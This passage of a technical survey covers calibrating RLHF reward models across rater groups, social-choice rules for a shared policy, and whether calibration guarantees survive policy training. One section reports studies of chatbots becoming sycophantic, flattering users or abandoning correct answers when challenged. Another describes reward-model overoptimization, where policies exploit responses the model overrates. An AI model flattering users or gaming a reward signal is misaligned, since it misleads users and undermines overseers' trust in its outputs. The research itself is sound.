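Platt scaling raised the judge's accuracy by only about 1.4 points on average, compared with 4.6 for CaLLM. However, CaLLM received embeddings of the responses as well as the judge's confidence, so it could learn both what people prefer and where the judge is biased. The experiments did not include an ordinary classifier trained on the same inputs and labels, so it's unclear how much of the extra accuracy depends on multicalibration.

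### Evidence from other prediction tasks

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, with tasks such as predicting income, mortgage approval and loan default. They started with a logistic regression and measured the average reduction in multicalibration error, both for a large collection of automatically generated groups and for a short list of fewer than 15 groups:

| Method | Reduction, generated groups | Reduction, short list |
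|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Another tree-based method, given the short list | 12% | 51% |
| Original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, given the short list | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

Isotonic regression, another simple recalibration method, maps old predictions to new ones with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never slopes downward. MCGrad's advantage was much smaller on the short list. It had the lowest error on only five of the 11 datasets, although the two other multicalibration methods, unlike MCGrad, took the groups as input.

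These experiments have the same weakness as CaLLM. Adding decision trees to a logistic regression makes the model more flexible, and a more flexible model might be better calibrated for many groups even without an algorithm designed for that purpose.

This objection applies less to Meta's production tests. Meta ran 27 online experiments on models that already used boosted decision trees and Platt scaling, and replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad gave significantly better results in 24 of them. On another of Meta's platforms, MCGrad reduced the average penalty for 88.7% of 120 models, although the median reduction was only 1.4%. The reported production results cover overall performance and calibration, so they show that MCGrad can improve real systems, but not that it made them more reliable for particular groups.

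### When ordinary training is enough

Earlier work was less encouraging. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets with 10 kinds of model, including a language model with 90 million parameters. Multicalibration usually requires holding back some labelled data for the correction, so they let the uncorrected models train on that data too, to make the comparison fair. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well multicalibrated without correction, and isotonic regression was often competitive with algorithms designed for multicalibration.

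Tax and colleagues say their results contradict this, but *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) contains an example that supports it. In a test on US census data about laptop computers, isotonic regression reduced a model's multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while a tree-based correction reduced it only to 0.042. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon still consider it an open question whether multicalibration justifies taking data away from ordinary training.

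The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a census dataset with 3.2 million cases, but by only 4% on a credit dataset with 30,000 and 3% on a medical dataset with 11,000, where the starting model had little detectable error. PRISM, with about 27,000 pairs, is closer in size to the two smaller datasets.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to do well. Suppose a neural network is miscalibrated for a group that a much smaller network could identify. Adding the smaller network as a correction would reduce the squared error, as in the original correction algorithm. So if no such addition can improve a network, it is already multicalibrated for these groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument. But as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out, we can't tell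 from the theory which groups a given network will cover.

This argument applies only to groups that the network can identify from its inputs, so it doesn't cover groups of raters if the reward model is rater-blind. For a rater-aware model, ordinary training might be enough.

### Do more groups make predictions better?

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (October 2026), Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata studied a related task, predicting whether a language model's answer is correct. A developer might want such predictions to be calibrated for each topic, because an error about medicine could be dangerous. They added groups based on the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. Another language model sorted the traces by answering questions about them, such as whether the trace expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim.

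Predictions that are accurate on average for a topic can still be wrong for groups of questions within it. For example, on computer-security questions where the predicted chance of a correct answer was between 70% and 80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the reasoning considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictions were too high for the first group and too low for the second, and these errors nearly cancelled out, as in the bereavement and wedding example.

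The method was tested on answers from Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to four sets of questions. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups made individual predictions more informative, reducing squared error on unseen questions by between 4.5% and 15.0%. Calibration for the worst topic stayed about the same, and neither version was better on every set.

Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can help only if they reveal errors that the original groups miss. Even then, the final model may be worse, because the algorithm makes the largest available correction at each step. Adding more rater attributes therefore may not improve a reward model. Attributes that are only weakly related to people's preferences would mostly add opportunities to fit noise.

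### The missing experiment on raters

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) comes closest to multicalibration for groups of raters. It proposes using information about the raters or expert analysis to sort people's labels into overlapping groups that reflect shared values, then training a model whose predictions are multicalibrated across these groups. But the method is for subjective labelling of individual texts, not choices between two chatbot responses. The model also takes the value groups as input, so a developer would need to know which groups apply before predicting a new person's label.

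Other work calibrates preference predictions without ensuring that they are calibrated for each group of raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language model judges to predict the share of people who prefer each response. Most existing datasets have too few ratings per comparison to estimate that share, so the paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate about 110,000 labels, which cannot show how real groups of people differ. Halpern and colleagues use ensembles that match the overall split of votes, and *PEBS* adjusts predictions for individuals.

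An experiment on PRISM could compare four models:

- a pooled reward model
- the same model with Platt scaling
- a rater-aware model with ordinary training
- a rater-aware model corrected with MCGrad

The comparison between the last two matters most, because it would separate the benefit of multicalibration from that of knowing who the rater is. As in Hansen and colleagues' experiments, the model with ordinary training should also receive the data that the other version holds back for correction.

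The researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results, and include combinations of rater attributes and topics. They should also avoid choosing response 1 at random, because errors in opposite directions could then cancel. CaLLM solved a similar problem with position by ordering responses alphabetically by the name of the model that wrote them. For raters, it might be more useful to put the more religious or the longer response first.

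The test must use people whose choices were not used for training or correction. *PEBS* trained on 1,113 people and held out 278, who supplied 5,402 pairs. A group that makes up 10% of raters would have about 28 people and 540 pairs in the held-out set. If the model's errors on the same person's choices have a correlation of 0.1, the 95% margin for the group's average error would be about seven percentage points. Rotating which people are held out, so that everyone is tested once, would reduce the margin to about three points.

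That would be precise enough to detect the 53-point gap in the bereavement example, or even a gap a tenth that size, but not to check calibration closely at many predicted values or for much smaller groups. Community Alignment, in which many people judged the same responses, could be a further check.

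## What can be done when groups prefer different responses?

If a chatbot can adapt to its users, a developer can guarantee every listed group a benefit within a known factor of what the best fixed response would give that group, even when the groups overlap. If the chatbot must answer everyone the same way, the developer has to decide whom to favour, even with perfect predictions.

### One response or several?

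Suppose a rater-aware model predicts all four cells of the bereavement example perfectly. The developer could still use any of the policies below. The figures are the share of raters who would get the answer they prefer:

| Policy | Neither | O only | R only | Both | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular answer for all | 80% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 63% |
| Religious answer for all | 20% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 37% |
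| Coin toss for all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each cell's majority choice | 80% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 71% |

Among policies that treat everyone alike, giving the secular answer satisfies the most people, but it leaves nine in ten of the older religious raters unsatisfied. Of these policies, choosing the answer by coin toss does the most for the worst-served cell, but it satisfies fewer people overall. Adapting the answer to each user's cell serves every cell at least as well as any shared policy could, but it requires knowing each user's attributes, which carries the privacy and stereotyping risks discussed earlier.

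The developer can't always adapt responses to the user, who may be anonymous, and may think the answer shouldn't depend on who asks. The developer then needs a rule for choosing a shared policy, and there are several. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising average benefit, limiting harm and resisting strategic voting as different objectives over the same set of possible outcomes.

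### Maximising average benefit

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a shared policy should maximise average benefit across types of user, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Their argument relies on the fact that a person's choices in the Bradley–Terry formula depend only on differences in benefit between responses.

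In the college-admissions chatbot example, omitting the Pell Grant gave higher-income students a benefit of 6 and lower-income students 1, while mentioning it gave them 5 and 10. A rule that maximises the lowest benefit would mention the grant, because the lowest benefit is then 5 instead of 1. Adding ten points to both of the lower-income students' benefits makes them 11 and 20. The lowest benefit is then 6 if the chatbot omits the grant and 5 if it mentions it, so the rule switches to omitting it, although nobody's choices have changed. Maximising the average still favours mentioning the grant, because both averages rise by 2, from 5 and 6 to 7 and 8.

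Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted average is the only rule that avoids this problem while scoring each response solely by its own benefits. They favour giving each person equal weight, but acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people.

A developer cannot identify the policy with the highest average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, as the Pell Grant example showed, and so needs some information about the raters. Even linking two comparisons by the same person helps to distinguish raters who are undecided from raters who disagree with each other. When 63% of votes go to the secular answer, about 40% of raters would choose it twice in a row if they are all equally undecided, compared with 63% if each has a fixed preference.

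Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let *d* be the average difference in benefit between two responses and *V* its variance across users. The share of people who choose the better response is approximately

σ(*d*) + ½σ″(*d*)*V*

When *d* is positive, the second derivative σ″ is negative, so disagreement moves the share toward 50%. Ordinary DPO would therefore underestimate the average benefit. Estimating *V* from linked comparisons corrects part of the error.

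A developer can recover the average difference in benefit between two responses exactly if someone of every type judges every comparison. The method keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that all types choose response 1, divided by the chance that all choose response 2, is *e* raised to the sum of their differences in benefit. This sum is the average difference multiplied by the number of types.

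Keeping only unanimous comparisons wastes a lot of data. If one rater from each of the four cells judged the bereavement comparison, all four would agree only 6% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any standard loss that trains the policy directly and converges on the right answer must discard comparisons on which raters disagree. A developer can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but that takes more computation and storage.

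The unanimous method was tested on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation redrew each type's choice until all three agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how much data a developer would lose with real raters.

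### Protecting the worst-off group

Another option is to give priority to the group that benefits least. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) began *MaxMin-RLHF* with an impossibility result for single reward models. The resulting policy must serve some groups worse than a policy trained for them alone, because pooled training averages the groups' preferences. They derived a lower bound on this loss that rises as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks.

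Their experiments with simulated raters show how this happens. GPT-4 played members of two groups with different preferences, and the researchers varied how many of each supplied training data:

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage occurred by a ratio of 2:1, when the minority still made up a third of the raters.

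MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model for each group and looks for the policy that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − (penalty for moving away from the starting policy)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps. In the simulations, this sorted every rater correctly after four rounds, but the groups had sharply different preferences.

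On one pair of groups, responses from the MaxMin-RLHF policy beat those of the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time when the two groups' data was in a 10:1 ratio, and 56.0% and 52.0% when it was split evenly. The even split is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from one. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so it is weak evidence about real people.

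The arbitrary zero point that reversed the Pell Grant decision is a problem for this method too. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that if one group's scores are lower than all the others' for every response, the policy will largely follow that group. They adjust each group's scores by subtracting a baseline calculated from that group's scores for the starting policy's responses. Adding ten points to a group's scores also adds ten to its baseline, so the change cancels out. But the result then depends on the starting policy, and there is no special reason to treat that policy as a fair reference point.

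Wang and colleagues also reduce the computation needed. They train one policy per group, then combine the policies by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a chosen power, without further reinforcement learning. The combined policy performed about as well as MaxMin-RLHF in their tests.

### Nash learning and distortion

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no information about groups. It treats the choice of policy as a game in which two players each propose a policy. A player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the other's. In equilibrium, no alternative can beat the learned policy on average.

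If one response beats each of the others in a majority vote, Nash learning gives that response, unless the limit on moving away from the starting policy prevents it. In the earlier example with three answers, pooled training ranks the blended answer first, but Nash learning picks the secular answer because 55% of raters prefer it to each of the others. When majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy randomises between the three responses.

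In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average benefit a developer could lose by learning only from comparisons. They divide the average benefit of the best available policy by that of the learned policy. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio of 2 means that people get, on average, half the benefit they could have had. A method's distortion is the highest ratio it can produce over all possible populations.

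They assume that benefits range from 0 to 1 and that a person chooses response 1 over response 2 with probability σ(β(*u*₁ − *u*₂)), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the benefits to that person. Here β measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. (It is unrelated to the β that controlled policy training in the first section.)

Unreliable choices can help the learner, because people who care less about the outcome choose more randomly. When the Pell Grant benefits are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, higher-income students lose 0.1 from the information and lower-income students gain 0.9. With β = 4, higher-income students choose the response that omits the grant only 60% of the time, while lower-income students choose the one that mentions it 97% of the time. Mentioning the grant then wins 52% of all choices, so Nash learning picks the more beneficial response. With β = 10, higher-income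 students choose more consistently, so omitting the grant wins 58% of all choices and the distortion is 1.2.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β/2) × (*e*^β + 1) / (*e*^β − 1)

| β | Chance of choosing a benefit of 1 over a benefit of 0 | Maximum distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
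| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

No method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 4 and there are many possible responses. One special response gives 17% of users a benefit of 1 and everyone else nothing. Every other response gives the other 83% a benefit of 0.1 and the 17% nothing. The special response has an average benefit of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of the others. Yet every comparison comes out 50:50 because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so no algorithm can tell from these choices which response is special.

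Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. Its distortion can reach roughly β even when the policy can move freely, and can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay near its starting point. The exponential case arises when the responses that raters most often compare differ from those the policy can give. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report a more favourable result by Oko and colleagues (2026). If the starting policy supplies the responses for comparison and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF is at most a constant times β.

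All these bounds concern the average over the whole population. In the bereavement example, Nash learning would always give the secular answer and fail most of the older religious raters.

### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues extend the distortion guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy depend on the user. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), works on a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. The developer lists the groups in advance and knows which ones each user belongs to, both in training and in use. Each person in the training data makes one comparison.

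The policy chooses responses by a lottery that gives each response a certain probability. The lottery can differ between users with different group memberships, but it must stay within a set distance of a reference lottery. Each group's benchmark is the best single lottery that could be used for all its members within the same limit.

If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning separately for each. But an older religious user belongs to O, R and the group of everyone, and can receive only one lottery. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would again create many cells with too little data in each.

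GLHF instead has one learner per group. Each learner has its own lottery and a weight that reflects how well it has done, and training proceeds as follows:

1. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of the learners for that user's groups. Learners with higher weights count for more.
2. Show the user one response drawn from this mixture and another drawn at random from the rest, and record which they choose.
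3. Give the chosen response a positive score and the rejected one a negative score. Beating a response that the mixture gives often earns a higher score.
4. In every group the user belongs to, shift the learner's lottery toward the chosen response. Raise the learner's weight if its lottery would have scored better than the mixture, and lower it if it would have scored worse.

After the last comparison, the final policy averages the mixtures from every round.

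Suppose there are only two answers, the mixture gives the secular one 70% of the time, and an older religious user chooses the religious one. The religious answer scores 0.7 and the secular answer −0.3. The mixture's score is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. A learner that gives the religious answer 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3, so its weight rises, while one that gives it 10% of the time scores −0.2, so its weight falls.

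The mixture always scores zero, so gains in some learners' weights balance losses in others', apart from small adjustments when learning rates change. A learner therefore can't outperform the mixture in its group for long, because its weight would grow until it dominated the mixture. The updates to each learner's lottery also ensure that no fixed lottery can outperform that learner for long, so no fixed lottery can beat the final policy by much in any group.

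### How many comparisons GLHF needs

Define the margin of a rival lottery as the share of a group's choices it would win against the learned policy, minus the share it would lose. With high probability, the margin of every permitted lottery in every listed group is at most

8√*x* + 8*x*, where *x* = *RH* / (*Tp*)

*T* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the group mass, so *Tp* is the expected number of comparisons from the group. With *m* responses, *R* is *m* − 1 if the algorithm chooses pairs as described above, and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 if it chooses them uniformly at random. For 100 responses, *R* is 99 with the first method and 4,950 with the second. *H* grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with the distance the policy may move from the reference lottery.

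With four responses, six groups, a group mass of 0.1, a distance limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it takes about 1.9 million comparisons to limit the margin to 0.1, so that no rival wins by more than 55% to 45%. Increasing the number of groups to 6,000 raises this to about 4.7 million comparisons, or 2.5 times as many. A group a tenth the size needs about ten times as many comparisons.

These numbers are probably much larger than a typical problem needs. The algorithm performed well in an experiment with around 3,000 comparisons, even though at that size the formula gives a limit above 1, the largest possible margin, for every group except the one containing everyone.

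### From choices to benefit

A policy that rarely loses comparisons might still provide little benefit, so the proof has to convert the guarantee about margins into one about benefits. It uses the same two slopes as the bound for Nash learning.

If one response gives someone a benefit of *u* and another gives *v*, the first one's expected margin is 2σ(β(*u* − *v*)) − 1. As the gap *u* − *v* grows from 0 to 1, this curve starts with slope *a* = β/2 and gradually flattens. Its average slope over the whole range is *c* = 2σ(β) − 1, which is smaller than *a*. For any benefits between 0 and 1,

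margin ≤ *au* − *cv*

If *u* is at least as large as *v*, the margin is at most *a*(*u* − *v*). If *u* is smaller, the margin is negative and at most *c*(*u* − *v*). Neither bound exceeds *au* − *cv*.

Now let *u* be the benefit that a random member of the group gets from GLHF, and *v* the benefit from the group's best fixed lottery. Let *W* and *W*\* be their averages over the group. GLHF loses to this lottery by at most some small margin ε, so

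−ε ≤ *aW* − *cW*\*, and therefore *W* ≥ (*c*/*a*)*W*\* − ε/*a*

With enough data, ε approaches zero and the group's distortion *W*\*/*W* is at most *a*/*c*. This is the same factor as for Nash learning, about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4, but it now holds for every listed group. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better factor when the groups reveal nothing about what their members want.

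Every group is guaranteed at least 92% of its benchmark when β = 1, which is reassuring, but only 48% when β = 4, which is weak. A developer also doesn't know β, which depends on how strongly people's choices follow their interests.

### Groups whose members agree

The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members want similar things. Let *D* be the benefit that members would get on average if each received their favourite response, minus *W*\*. It measures how much the group loses by having to share one lottery. Brodkey and colleagues prove that

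*W* ≥ *W*\* − ε/*c* − (*a*/*c* − 1)*D*

This result comes from applying the inequality above to how far each response falls short of a person's favourite, instead of to the benefit itself. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the policy is allowed to give it, *D* is zero and the distortion approaches 1 as data accumulates.

Suppose each rater in the bereavement example gets a benefit of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other, and β is 4. For the older religious raters, the religious answer gives an average benefit of 0.9, so *D* is 0.1. If the developer lists them as a group, their average benefit is at least 0.79 with unlimited data, a distortion of at most 1.14. For the evenly split R-only raters, *D* is 0.5 and this formula guarantees nothing, so only the general factor of 2.07 applies. A group is therefore useful when membership in it predicts what a rater wants.

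Distortion can fall below 1 for a mixed group, because GLHF can give the group's members different responses. In the four-cell example, the best single response satisfies 63% of people, while choosing a response for each cell satisfies 71%, so the distortion is 0.89.

The developer should still include the whole population as one of the listed groups, because distortion can be higher in the population than in any smaller group listed. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common kinds of user, all of whom get a benefit of 1 from response A and 0 from response B. One listed group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second kind has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 in the whole population, because the users who get A count toward both groups' averages.

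### Testing GLHF on coffee and explanations of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside some people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home. They turned each training participant's ratings into a single comparison and measured benefit using other participants' ratings.

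In the other experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 characters who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Four of the answers were correct and two were wrong. The researchers combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents.

The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many repetitions:

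| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, serving the four options with equal probability was better for the worst-served group than either method that learned a single set of probabilities for everyone. Those methods helped the population on average but moved away from what some groups liked. When Nash learning was allowed to move further from equal probabilities, it did better for the population as a whole but worse for women, older people and people with less expertise.

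In these tests, participants always chose the option they had rated higher, except in ties. This is equivalent to an infinite β, for which the theory provides no guarantee. With β = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the sky, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for Nash learning. These results are also far better than the worst-case factor of 2.07.

The experiments show that knowing a person's groups helps, but not that GLHF is the best way to use that knowledge, because none of the rival methods was given the groups. The researchers also chose some groups for their disagreement with the majority, which favours a method that adapts. Choosing between four coffees is also much simpler than writing a response. A chatbot has to handle endless prompts and possible responses, and GLHF as tested cannot apply what it learns from one prompt to another.

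### Does adapting to a group make a chatbot sycophantic?

A common objection to adapting to each group's preferences is that it rewards a chatbot for telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy when the chatbot agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy.

In August 2026, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues published a direct test, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They used three methods to adapt four open models, with three to eight billion parameters, to 13 American demographic groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. One method only named the group in the prompt. The other two, DPO and supervised fine-tuning (which imitates preferred answers), trained the models on responses that reflected the group's most common answers to Pew surveys.

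The researchers then measured seven kinds of sycophancy. Some tests checked whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one or asked, "Are you sure?" Others used online forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had decided that they had. The test prompts did not indicate the user's group, so the results reflect lasting changes in the trained models rather than reactions to a particular user.

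Adapting models to a group had mixed effects on sycophancy. Models trained with DPO on Republicans' answers became less validating of the forum users in all four cases, while those trained on Democrats' answers became more validating in three of four. The models trained on Democrats' answers gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. The group had no detectable effect on how readily a model accepted a user's false suggestion.

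Zhao and colleagues warn that opposite changes can cancel out in a single sycophancy score, so developers should report each measure separately for each group. Models trained with DPO matched the group's opinions better than fine-tuned models in 83% of cases, and their other behaviour changed less.

These results are preliminary, because the researchers trained each version only once and used small models. Some of the changes may not be sycophancy. A model that has learned a group's views about family duty might judge a forum post differently because of those views, rather than to please the author. The study also leaves out a risk of adapting to individuals. Zhao and colleagues cite other work in which giving a model memories of its user increased sycophancy.

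Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, offer a broader defence of adapting to users. They model a market in which AI companies have their own goals (a drug manufacturer, for example, wants doctors to prescribe its products) and each user picks the model that most helps them make good decisions. Suppose each company's goals can be split into a separate part for each user, and each user's interests match a weighted combination of the companies' parts for that user, with no negative weights. Then, if companies can offer each user a different model, competition serves every user about as well as a fully aligned model that had only the information all the companies share.

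If each company must offer everyone the same model, the market can fail under the same condition. A company may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. Collina and colleagues construct an example in which no user gets anything useful.

But this argument assumes that users can recognise which model helps them most. People may prefer a flattering model to a more accurate one, in which case competition could encourage sycophancy.

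### Disagreements that preferences should not settle

A developer can limit the harm by deciding which disagreements to settle using the groups' preferences. Shirali and colleagues suggest that one policy for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Coyne's account, which treats raters as sources of evidence, supports a single policy for factual questions.

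None of the methods above makes this distinction on its own. If a group preferred one of the false explanations of why the sky is blue, GLHF would learn to give it to that group, and this would count as a success. The developer would have to remove the false answers from the list before training. The groups could still choose between technical and plain versions of correct answers, which is the kind of difference worth adapting to.

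Safety raises another problem, because the people a response could harm may not be among the raters. When a user asks how to get into a partner's iPhone, the partner's interests matter even if everyone in the user's group would like the chatbot to help.

Some responses mix facts and values. A bereaved user might welcome a suggestion to pray or a statement that the dead person is in heaven. A developer could have the chatbot suggest prayer to religious users without taking a position on whether their beliefs are true. But saying that the person is in heaven is a claim about the world, so the developer has to decide whether the chatbot should say it to anyone.

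## Does the guarantee survive training a policy on the reward model?

Multicalibration doesn't automatically survive policy training, because it is a guarantee about the responses that raters compared, and training changes the responses the policy produces. The guarantee still holds if the change is modest and the developer allowed for it when listing groups. But reinforcement learning can change the responses too much for any useful guarantee to hold, and the developer then needs new judgements from every group as training proceeds.

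Reward models become less accurate during policy training even when raters aren't divided into groups. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that this happens because a reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, and the trained policy moves away from them. The scores keep rising while the quality that people perceive stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, both those that people like and those that the reward model overrates.

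### How a calibrated model can overrate the winners

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give a formula for how this changes the probability of each response, assuming that no two have the same score:

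new probability = *n* × ordinary probability × rank^(*n* − 1)

The rank is the share of ordinary responses to the same prompt that score lower. With *n* = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as common, while one at the median almost disappears.

Calibration partly protects against this kind of selection because it holds separately at each value the model predicts. Making comparisons with high predictions more common therefore does no harm in itself. But best-of-*n* selects responses by their rank within a prompt, and the same prediction can correspond to different ranks for different prompts.

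Suppose a reward model is calibrated for religious raters. When it predicts a 70% chance that they will prefer response 1, half the comparisons are about recipes and half are about personal advice:

| Prompts | Religious raters who prefer response 1 | Rank of response 1 | Change in frequency with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 60% | 0.99 | × 13.8 |
| Personal advice | 80% | 0.50 | × 0.0005 |

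Before selection, the two errors cancel and the prediction of 70% is right on average. After selection, nearly all the comparisons with this prediction are about recipes, so only 60% of religious raters prefer response 1. The model is now miscalibrated for this group, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### When the guarantee carries over

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proved a general result about such changes. If a model is multicalibrated for a list that includes the difference between an old population and a new one, its average prediction will be nearly right in the new population too. The result was intended for surveys and medical studies. No published work seems to apply it to policy training, but the derivation is short.

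Let *w*(*X*) be the weight of a comparison, meaning how many times as often it appears under the new policy as in the original data. For a group *g* and a predicted value *v*,

E_new[*g*(*X*) · 1{*p*(*X*) = *v*} · (*v* − *Y*)] = E_old[*w*(*X*) · *g*(*X*) · 1{*p*(*X*) = *v*} · (*v* − *Y*)]

In words, the group's error on new responses is its old error, reweighted by how much more often each comparison now appears.

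Let *W* be the largest weight. Dividing every weight by *W* gives numbers between 0 and 1, so *g*(*X*) · *w*(*X*)/*W* acts like a group in which some cases are only partial members. If the developer listed this weighted group and the multicalibration error is at most *e*, adding up the errors over all predicted values gives

new error for the group ≤ *W* × *e*

This error is weighted by group mass, as before. Changing the responses doesn't change who the raters are, so dividing by the group mass still gives the error within the group.

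The derivation assumes that raters would judge a given comparison as they did before. Kim and colleagues make the equivalent assumption about their populations. This assumption could fail for chatbots, because a phrase that people find charming once may irritate them when it appears in every reply.

The developer must also list the right weighting. For best-of-*n*, the right weighting depends on how the reward model ranks responses, and correcting the model can change those ranks. The developer can keep selecting responses with the old model and use the corrected one only to predict raters' preferences. Alternatively, the developer can update the weighted groups during the correction, since Ye and Li's boosting algorithm allows groups that depend on the current predictions.

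### Picking the best of 16 responses

If the developer compares a best-of-*n* response with an ordinary one, the weight is at most *n*. This is because a response can be chosen only if it is among the *n* that the language model wrote, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its ordinary probability.

If both responses are winners, the weight can reach *n*². Ackermann and colleagues show that a comparison's weight is the product of the weights of its two responses. For a group with a mass of 0.1, the bounds are:

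| Multicalibration error | Comparison | Largest weight | Limit on the error inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Best of 16 against ordinary | 16 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | Best of 16 against ordinary | 16 | 1.6 (no information) |
| 0.001 | Best of 4 against best of 4 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | Best of 16 against best of 16 | 256 | 2.56 (no information) |

Even the limit of 0.16 requires a lot of data, since an error of 0.001 takes about a million comparisons for a few fixed groups and up to a billion for longer lists of groups.

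These are worst cases, in which the reward model is most wrong on the most heavily weighted comparisons. The true error could be far smaller. But a developer can't assume the weights and errors are unrelated, because selecting responses with high scores favours those the reward model overrates.

### Why reinforcement learning can exceed any such limit

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of *n* to cap the weight. As the first section explained, the ideal trained policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β*r*) and rescales. Suppose one response starts with a probability of one in a million and scores five points more than all the others, which are tied:

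| β | Weight of the top response | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 21,600 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 766,000 | 77% |
| 4 | 998,000 | 99.8% |

As β grows, the weight approaches one divided by the response's starting probability, which is far below one in a million for most long responses. Even at β = 2, keeping the error within 0.16 in a group of mass 0.1 would require a multicalibration error below one in a million. Achieving that would take almost two trillion comparisons under the most favourable formula.

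A strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps preserve the guarantee. If all scores lie within a range of *R* points, no response's weight can exceed e^(β*R*). But a stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can improve.

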